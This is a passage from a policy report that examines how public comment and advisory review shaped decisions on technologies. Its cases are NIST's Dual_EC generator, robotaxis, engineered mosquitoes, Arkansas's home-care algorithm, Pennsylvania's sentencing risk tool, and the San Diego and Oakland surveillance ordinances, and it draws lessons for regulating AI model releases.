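The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves the encryption methods that the US government uses and many companies adopt. Encryption needs random numbers that nobody can guess. In 2006 NIST approved a way of generating them called Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC). Its design contained two constants, and anyone who had secretly chosen them in a particular way could use a little of its output to predict the rest, which would let them read messages that other people thought were secure.

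Outside experts warned NIST about the proposed generator before its approval. In comments published on the cr.yp.to blog (2014), the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein pointed to two independent studies from early 2006 that had already shown that the generator was faulty. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reports that cryptographers had worried about it from the beginning. NIST approved it anyway and did not advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after news reports that the National Security Agency had tampered with the standard.

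In a presentation to other cryptographers, NIST's Kelsey (2015) listed the causes of what went wrong with Dual_EC. NIST lacked expertise in this kind of mathematics and had relied on the NSA for it. The editing committee had "ignored or minimized feedback from outside". Dual_EC also had a champion on a related standards committee, and people wanted products that already used it to comply with the new standard.

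The result is unusually easy to judge, because a random number generator is no use if someone can predict its output. By that standard, the commenters were right and NIST was wrong. The practical harm may have been small. Ronald Rivest, one of the experts who reviewed the affair, thought that few people had used the generator but that NIST's credibility had suffered considerably, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*. NIST's advisory committee concluded that the institute could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess it and "reject it when warranted".

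NIST got much more from outsiders than it had with Dual_EC when it held an open competition for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It published the candidate designs and invited cryptographers to attack them, and they broke several before NIST could adopt them as standards. In both cases outsiders had the full design and enough skill to find the faults. But NIST could easily drop a broken candidate from the competition because it had others, whereas some of the people involved with Dual_EC were already committed to it.

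### Robotaxis in San Francisco

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission considered whether to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It heard six and a half hours of public comment and then voted 3–1 in favour, as Mission Local (2023) reported. According to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, opposition was heavy and the commission had already postponed the vote twice. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners who voted in favour, had been a lawyer for Cruise.

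The testimony could change little because the commission had settled the main requirements in an earlier decision. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approves Cruise's request on the ground that the company had met those requirements. The commission acknowledged continuing problems with public safety and data reporting but left them to a later rulemaking. Consumer Watchdog complained that the commissioners had considered the question very narrowly and that many reported safety problems were not in the official record. Reynolds himself said in a CPUC press release that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

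In October, less than three months after the vote, a Cruise car had a serious accident and the state suspended the company's driverless service. The accident doesn't show that the commission should have listened to the opponents, because a vote against fares would not have taken the cars off the road. Both companies could already give free driverless rides all over the city, day and night, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), a law firm's summary. A single accident is also poor evidence about a whole technology, and Waymo, which the commission approved on the same day, kept its permit when Cruise lost its own.

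It is fairer to judge the decision by whether the commission had enough evidence to know if the cars were safer than human drivers, and by Reynolds's own account it did not. The most useful comment would probably have asked the commission to require specific data as a condition of approval, such as how many times the cars blocked a fire engine per 100,000 miles. The better place to ask was the rulemaking that set the conditions, which residents had missed if they first took notice when the cars filled their streets.

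A weakness in the proposal to consult the public only on general rules is that people often do not know what to ask for until they have seen the product.

### Engineered mosquitoes in Florida

The British company Oxitec wanted to shrink local populations of a disease-spreading mosquito species by releasing genetically engineered males, which don't bite and whose female offspring die as larvae. According to the EPA, Oxitec asked the agency for permission to test this for two years on up to 6,600 acres in Florida and Texas.

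The EPA took comments for 30 days in September and October 2019. The Center Square (2020), a news service, counted 31,174 people against the plan and 56 for it. The EPA granted the permit on 1 May 2020. State and local officials also had to agree, and did. The count doesn't include how many objectors raised a point the EPA had missed, so it doesn't show that the agency ignored good evidence.

Some residents had a better complaint, about when documents were released. In *FKMCD Oxitec Fact Sheet Webinar 5*, a question-and-answer document from the Florida Keys Mosquito Control District, someone asked why twelve documents had appeared on the EPA's website only after the approval. The district cited the regulation on such notices and the EPA's explanation of its usual practice. Even if the EPA followed its rules, people who wanted to criticise the evidence could not have used those documents during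 the comment period.

Earlier local votes had more effect than the 31,000 objections did. In 2016 residents of Key Haven, where Oxitec had first planned to release mosquitoes, voted against the trial in a non-binding referendum, while the surrounding county voted for it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that officials then approved a trial elsewhere in the Keys. The move respected Key Haven's vote but did nothing for opponents who lived near the new site.

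The obvious standard is whether the mosquito population fell without harm to people or wildlife. Nobody could have known that in 2019, because the trial was meant to find out. The EPA could cancel the permit at any time, which made the uncertainty easier to accept. In March 2022, after reviewing the available data and another round of comments, the agency extended the testing in the Keys to April 2024 (EPA, *Following Review of Available Data and Public Comments*, 2022).

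### When comment helped

The table compares what outsiders could examine in each case and how free the decision-maker still was to change course, since both seem to have mattered.

| Case | What outsiders could examine | How open the decision was | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratory plans and rival experts | Open, since Harvard hadn't built the laboratory and the city could refuse it | The city added safeguards |
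| Drone identification | A detailed technical proposal | Open, since nobody had to comply yet | The FAA dropped the internet requirement |
| Body scanners | Machines in use, but not the TSA's secret operating procedures | Mostly closed, with hundreds of scanners installed | A narrower definition and better cost estimates |
| Dual_EC | The full design | Mostly closed, because insiders favoured the design and products already used it | Nothing for seven years |
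| Post-quantum encryption | The full designs | Open, with several rival candidates | Broken candidates dropped out |
| Robotaxis | Cars on the street, but too little safety data | Narrow, since the commission had already set the requirements | Little; the commission left safety problems for later |
| Engineered mosquitoes | Part of the file | Open in law | The EPA approved the trial; earlier votes had moved the site |

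Comment seems to help most when outsiders can test a specific thing while the decision is still open. The best evidence is the contrast between Dual_EC and the later competition, because the same institute received the same kind of criticism from the same profession and handled it differently. In Cambridge and in the drone case, outsiders got useful changes without testing anything, by comparing a specific proposal with what they knew about sewers or model aircraft.

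Seven cases can't prove the pattern. They are famous disputes, and people tend to remember a proceeding because it went unusually well or badly. Thousands of routine ones might look different. The cases also differ in other ways that could explain the results. Cambridge gave its board four months and access to both sides' experts, while the EPA gave the public 30 days to comment through a web page. Openness also has to be judged from facts that existed before the comments arrived, such as whether anyone had bought the machines and whether the decision-maker had the power to refuse. Otherwise, it is easy to call a decision "open" merely because it changed. The EPA's decision on mosquitoes was open by this standard, but the comments still didn't stop it, so openness doesn't guarantee influence.

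The historian Luis Campos, in Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, thinks people weigh the prospects and risks of new technologies in much the same way now as they did 50 years ago. But frontier models differ from earlier technologies in ways that affect what commenters can achieve.

Cryptographers could attack a candidate encryption method on their own computers for as long as they liked. Most people commenting on a closed model would have only a written description of it. Cleared reviewers could use the model under supervision, but for weeks rather than years. Their findings would also be harder to interpret than a cryptographer's. A broken encryption method is unfit for use, but a model that gets 2% of drug doses wrong may be better or worse than a nurse's other sources.

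Cambridge could refuse Harvard's laboratory because a laboratory needs a physical site. But the chair of Harvard's biohazards committee asked, "Why talk just about Cambridge?", since an escaped organism could travel anywhere. An AI model can be released in every city at once from a data centre that none of them regulates, so a city council would have almost no control over its release. A national law could apply to sales within the country, and developers would find that harder to avoid than Gilbert found a city ordinance.

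The robotaxi case most resembles the release of a closed model. Cruise's cars were already on the road when people testified, and the state could take them off within weeks of an accident. A government with similar powers over a closed model could accept more uncertainty at the comment stage, provided it collected the data California's commissioners lacked.

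## Public comment on government algorithms and surveillance tools

State and city governments have had to consult the public about automated systems, including software that sets home-care hours, advises judges or records where cars go. These consultations are the closest precedents for public comment on AI releases, although in every case a government was using the system.

### The home-care algorithm in Arkansas

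Arkansas pays for carers to help disabled people on low incomes with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Until 2016, a nurse asked each person more than 280 questions and then decided how many hours of help to give. From January 2016, the nurse still asked the same questions, but an algorithm set the hours. It sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours, according to *ARChoices*, a guide by the Legal Aid of Arkansas lawyers who later sued. They write that the state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers.

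The state's Department of Human Services did publish a notice before the change. Arkansas law requires at least 30 days' notice of a new rule, giving either its terms or a description of the subjects and issues involved. The department's notice of 1 December 2015 did not mention the algorithm. The full proposed rule did, but few recipients would have had a reason to look for it, because the department had written to tell them that their programme was changing its name and that they would "continue to receive the same services".

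Seven recipients sued in January 2017. One of them, Ledgerwood, has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity. The department had cut Ledgerwood's care from 56 hours a week to 32. The seven had lost 43% of their hours on average. Among all recipients, the algorithm had reduced hours for 47% and increased them for 43% by May 2016. The plaintiffs argued that the most severely disabled people had lost the most.

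The Arkansas Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiffs in November 2017, in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The opinion, which Legal Aid of Arkansas reprinted in a packet for its board, upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from reassessing the seven or cutting their hours. To keep that order, the plaintiffs had to show two things:

- They would suffer harm that money could not repair. They swore that they had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes and missed treatments.
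- They would probably win at trial. The court thought they would, because the notice had left out the algorithm, and under state law a rule is invalid unless the agency substantially complies with the notice procedure.

The justices did not consider whether the algorithm was accurate or fair. This made the case much easier to win, since the plaintiffs needed no access to the software and could compare the notice with the rule. But it also meant the department could keep the same algorithm if it published a better notice.

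The ruling applies only to government because the Arkansas statute covers rules that state agencies adopt. A private insurer could have used the same formula without publishing notice. Poor notice is only one possible ground for challenging a government algorithm. The plaintiff in a lawsuit over a similar system in Nebraska wants an assessment process that complies with state law and constitutional due process, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*.

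### What the lawsuit achieved

On 14 May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the algorithm at all until it properly adopted a rule. Legislators approved an emergency rule the same week, without notifying the public in advance. Griffen suspended that rule and found the department in contempt of court, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reported. In April 2019 the state Supreme Court voted 5 to 2 to overturn the contempt finding, holding that the emergency rule had complied with Griffen's order. An agency that loses a case over notice can therefore sometimes avoid public comment a second time by declaring an emergency.

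The department also held an ordinary rulemaking, with five public hearings in July 2018. Disabled people testified that the algorithm had left them with too little care. Kim Hammer, a state representative, asked whether the state was "unfairly punishing" existing recipients so that it could serve more people, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Lawmakers rebuff rules on care hours* (2018). Officials had said the 2016 changes cleared a waiting list of 554 people. Hammer's question was a reasonable one for public debate, but the department should have asked it in 2015.

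Legislators approved the rule in September 2018. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Panel backs DHS rules for awarding care*, Hammer told the people who had testified that the algorithm was "not the system we want". Griffen lifted the ban in October, and the department replaced the algorithm in January 2019. The department was already working on the replacement when Hammer spoke, so the testimony may have had less effect than the lawsuit.

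The new method was not clearly better. About 30 people told Legal Aid that the department removed them from the programme after assessing them with it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2nd suit filed over in-home care cuts* describes a 71-year-old leukaemia patient whose weekly care hours fell from 33 to 24. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over cuts and terminations, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

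Griffen's ban also hurt people who were waiting for care. The department said it had no other approved way to assess anyone, and by the end of August 2018 it had 1,869 new enrollees without hours and 2,411 people overdue for reassessment. Luke Mattingly, who ran an agency for older people, agreed the cuts had been wrong but said that for someone with no care, "30 hours still goes a long way". Legal Aid wanted the state to go back to letting nurses decide, but a federal official told the state it could not rely on their discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

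If Arkansas had given proper notice in 2015, it would not have had to choose between an unlawful algorithm and no assessments. The judges in the body-scanner case avoided this kind of harm by leaving the machines in use, but the public then waited almost five years for a final rule.

The Arkansas Department of Human Services now seems to describe changes to its assessments more openly. In 2026 it gave the public 30 days to comment on revisions to its assessment manual, and it said in its *Notice of Rule Making* that some people would get a shorter assessment.

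### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

People in Pennsylvania could comment on an algorithm for years before any judge used it. A 2010 law ordered the state's Commission on Sentencing to adopt a tool to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. The commission published its first proposal in April 2015. In April 2018, it hoped to finish that June (Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing (2018)), but it published its fifth proposal in July 2019.

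The tool was meant to help judges find people who could safely receive an alternative to prison. It gives each defendant points for characteristics such as age, gender and previous convictions. Someone under 21 gets five points for age, and someone over 49 gets none. Totals run from 0 to 18, and a high or low total is a sign that the judge should find out more before sentencing.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) counts more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019 on the Pennsylvania sentencing commission's proposed scoring tool, nearly all of them negative. Critics argued that the police stop and arrest minorities more often, so a score based on criminal records would repeat that bias. Probation officers said they had no time to write the extra reports. The state bar association's delegates voted unanimously to ask the commission to reject the tool. Some witnesses doubted that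 anyone could build a fair one, according to WHYY's *Almost 10 years in, Pa. commission struggles to agree on sentencing reforms*.

The commission also asked a team of master's students at Carnegie Mellon University to review the tool. The table shows how the commission responded to the main criticisms from the public and the students.

| Criticism | What the commission did |
|---|---|
| Arrests are a poor and racially skewed measure of crime | Changed the tool to predict reconviction instead of rearrest |
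| A separate scale for crimes against people gave too many false alarms | Dropped the scale |
| The "high risk" label was often wrong | Raised the threshold from 10 points to 12 but kept the category |
| Scores and labels could prejudice judges | Hid them, leaving only a note about seeking more information |
| Counting gender might be unconstitutional | Kept gender |
| Probation offices had no money for extra reports | Adopted the tool without extra funding |

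Public comment can add to a technical review, as the dispute over the "high risk" label shows. According to the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), the tool classed 22,914 people as high risk, and 10,967 of them (48%) did not reoffend. The students thought this error rate was too high. The commission replied that the tool had correctly identified 11,947 of the 15,454 people who reoffended (77%).

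Both calculations are correct. A defendant has good reason to care about the first, because it gives the chance that a "high risk" label is wrong. An official who wants to miss as few reoffenders as possible will care more about the second. Statisticians have no special authority to decide which error matters more.

The commission had a good reason for rejecting the criticism about gender. The tool gave men one extra point because 35% of them reoffended, compared with 26% of women. Without that point, the tool would have classed 14.0% of women as high risk instead of 7.9%, and the label would have been wrong more often for women.

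The commission approved the tool 7 to 2 in September 2019 (Associated Press, *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges*, 2019). The ACLU of Pennsylvania, a civil-liberties group, still opposed it but told its members that their objections had made it "far better than the earlier versions".

The critics could not get the commission to abandon the tool, because the 2010 law required one. Commission staff told Pruss that the project had never had public support. A bill to repeal the requirement died in committee, according to LegiScan's *PA SB474* (2019). *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (Goldrosen and Strange, 2025) describes significant public scepticism about the tool's fairness despite the long and open process, which fits Bagley's argument that procedure does little to earn trust.

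### Why judges ignored the tool

The tool took effect in July 2020, and judges mostly ignored it. Pruss interviewed 15 of them in five counties. Only two said they regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. Several did not know where to find its recommendation on the sentencing form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview.

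Fifteen is a small sample, and Pruss discloses having supported campaigns against such technology. But the judges who agreed to talk were probably more interested in the tool than their colleagues. The commission's own analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

Public comment was partly responsible, because critics persuaded the commission to hide the scores, which left judges with a note that contained very little information. One judge wanted to see the calculation, and another would have preferred a plain "high, moderate, or low". Other causes included the pandemic, which disrupted the training, and the reports themselves, which nearly half of the judges found unhelpful.

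An ignored tool was a fairly good result for people who feared that the scores would lead to longer sentences, although The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* (2020) warned that even the limited version could affect sentences. Ten years of work had achieved nothing measurable for legislators who wanted fewer low-risk people in prison.

If patients objected that a medical model's risk scores would prejudice doctors, its developer could make the same kind of compromise by hiding the scores but keeping the alerts. Nurses would then receive warnings without reasons and might learn to dismiss them. Taking comments on the revised design would not necessarily prevent this, since Pennsylvania did so several times. A trial with a few judges might have revealed the problem before Pennsylvania began using its tool statewide.

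The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing's *Risk Assessment* page still listed the tool in 2026. The commission has also published a study that revalidates it.

### San Diego's backlog

Some American cities require a public report and a council vote before the police can use surveillance technology. This gives the public more influence than federal notice and comment does, because elected officials make the final decision. San Diego passed its law, the TRUST Ordinance, in August 2022, after residents discovered that the city's new energy-saving streetlights contained cameras and that the police were using the footage in investigations.

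According to KPBS (2024), the local public broadcaster, each city department lists its surveillance equipment, publishes a report on each item's use and effects, and holds community meetings. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, reviews the findings and advises the council, which votes.

The law also covered the roughly 300 technologies the city already had, from drones to internet search engines, and required a meeting on each one in each of the nine council districts. A city official calculated that this meant about 2,700 meetings a year, according to StateScoop.

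Departments originally had one year to get their existing tools approved. By July 2023 no tool had completed the process, and the council voted unanimously to allow three more years (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*). To meet the new deadline of September 2026, the city needed to review seven or eight technologies a month. In 2024 it had still reviewed only a few, according to the Times of San Diego. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board published the first version of its *TRUST Ordinances Compliance Guide* (2026) in March 2026, six months before the deadline.

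The public's interest was uneven. A debate about police cameras in December 2025 drew more people than the council chamber could hold. Three months later, when the board discussed the city's preparations for complying with the whole ordinance, nobody from the public commented in person or online, according to its minutes (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026).

San Diego could have avoided much of the backlog by starting with new purchases and the riskiest existing tools. A low-risk tool such as a search engine did not need nine public meetings. Reviewing tools before purchase, as AI Now proposed, would also have let the council refuse a tool before a department had trained its staff and come to rely on it. Withdrawing permission after that would be much harder, as Arkansas found when it had to stop using its algorithm.

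A law on AI releases would have the same problem on its first day, because hundreds of models are already in use. Lawmakers could exempt existing models until their next major update. This would leave some risky models unreviewed for a while, but officials would have time to examine new ones properly.

### Deciding what counts as surveillance

A broad definition also leads officials to ask for exemptions. In January 2024 San Diego's council amended the ordinance to exempt tools such as police databases and security cameras from public review. Some exemptions were sensible because the law was broad enough to cover search engines, but a police database can reveal far more about a person than a single camera can.

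The departments also make the first decision about whether a tool counts as surveillance, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). In spring 2026, Axios revealed a police contract for Flock Nova that the Privacy Advisory Board had not known about. The board's chair, Tim Blood, then sought a formal process for board members to help decide which tools the law covers (Axios, *San Diego privacy board seeks more police tech oversight*, 2026).

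Blood's idea would remove a conflict of interest. A department that wants a tool quickly has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover it, and the public may never hear of the decision. AI developers would have a similar reason to classify a major update as minor. A short public notice of each exemption would suit both cases.

Oakland, which has a similar ordinance, dealt with part of this problem in January 2021. The City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) clarified its definitions and specified when staff must notify the city's Privacy Advisory Commission. It also banned biometric surveillance technology, such as face recognition, and software that predicts crime. A ban means the public doesn't have to argue against each product separately, but it also rules out any better product developed later.

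### When a council overrules its advisers

Oakland's privacy commission can advise the council but not overrule it. In October 2025 it voted 4–2 against a plan to expand the police camera network with the company Flock Safety. Its concerns included the risk that Flock would share data, according to the Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). The plan then failed in a council committee, where two members voted against it. Hoodline (2025) reported that two commissioners resigned in November, frustrated that politicians were pressing ahead with surveillance technology despite the commission's concerns.

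The full council approved a two-year contract in December by 7 votes to 1. It kept about 290 cameras that read number plates and allowed up to 40 more that operators can turn and zoom. According to Particle News' *Oakland council approves two-year Flock deal to expand license plate camera network*, the council added several conditions:

- a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, or for out-of-state investigations of reproductive or gender-related care
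- two separate approvals for any new data-sharing
- independent audits every three months
- a new call for bids within 18 months.

The opponents therefore lost the vote but got conditions that addressed their main concern. The council also had evidence in favor of the cameras. The police reported that vehicle thefts fell 42% in 2025 and said the cameras had helped them arrest suspects. A one-year fall could have other causes, but the council did not have to treat the commission's concerns as decisive.

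The San Diego council's vote that month is also hard to classify as a success or a failure. The council approved the police department's policies for number-plate cameras, although most of the comments urged it to refuse, according to the Times of San Diego's *City Council backs SDPD surveillance policies despite opposition* (2025). But San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board had recommended approving the revised policy if the police made further changes. The board praised "substantial improvements" in the draft in its *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Revised ALPR* (2025). In a separate memo, it asked the police to revise their annual report to comply more fully with the ordinance.

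A board that reads several drafts can negotiate better wording, while a crowd at a single meeting mostly has to argue for yes or no. The crowd may still have been right. Many speakers feared that the city could not protect the data from federal immigration enforcement, and better wording helps only if the police follow it and the city checks that they do.

Such boards also do useful routine work. At a meeting in April 2026, Oakland's commissioners questioned the police about a tool that shows who is communicating but not what they say. The police agreed to state in their report that they had found no violations of the city's surveillance policy (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026), a claim that an auditor can check.

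Both councils had the power to refuse, which Pennsylvania's commission lacked, and both approved. Oakland's contract will expire after two years, so opponents will have another chance to object, with up to eight quarterly audits to cite. A law on AI could similarly make permission to sell a closed model temporary and require audits in the meantime. People who had warned about a particular harm could then return with evidence of whether it had happened.
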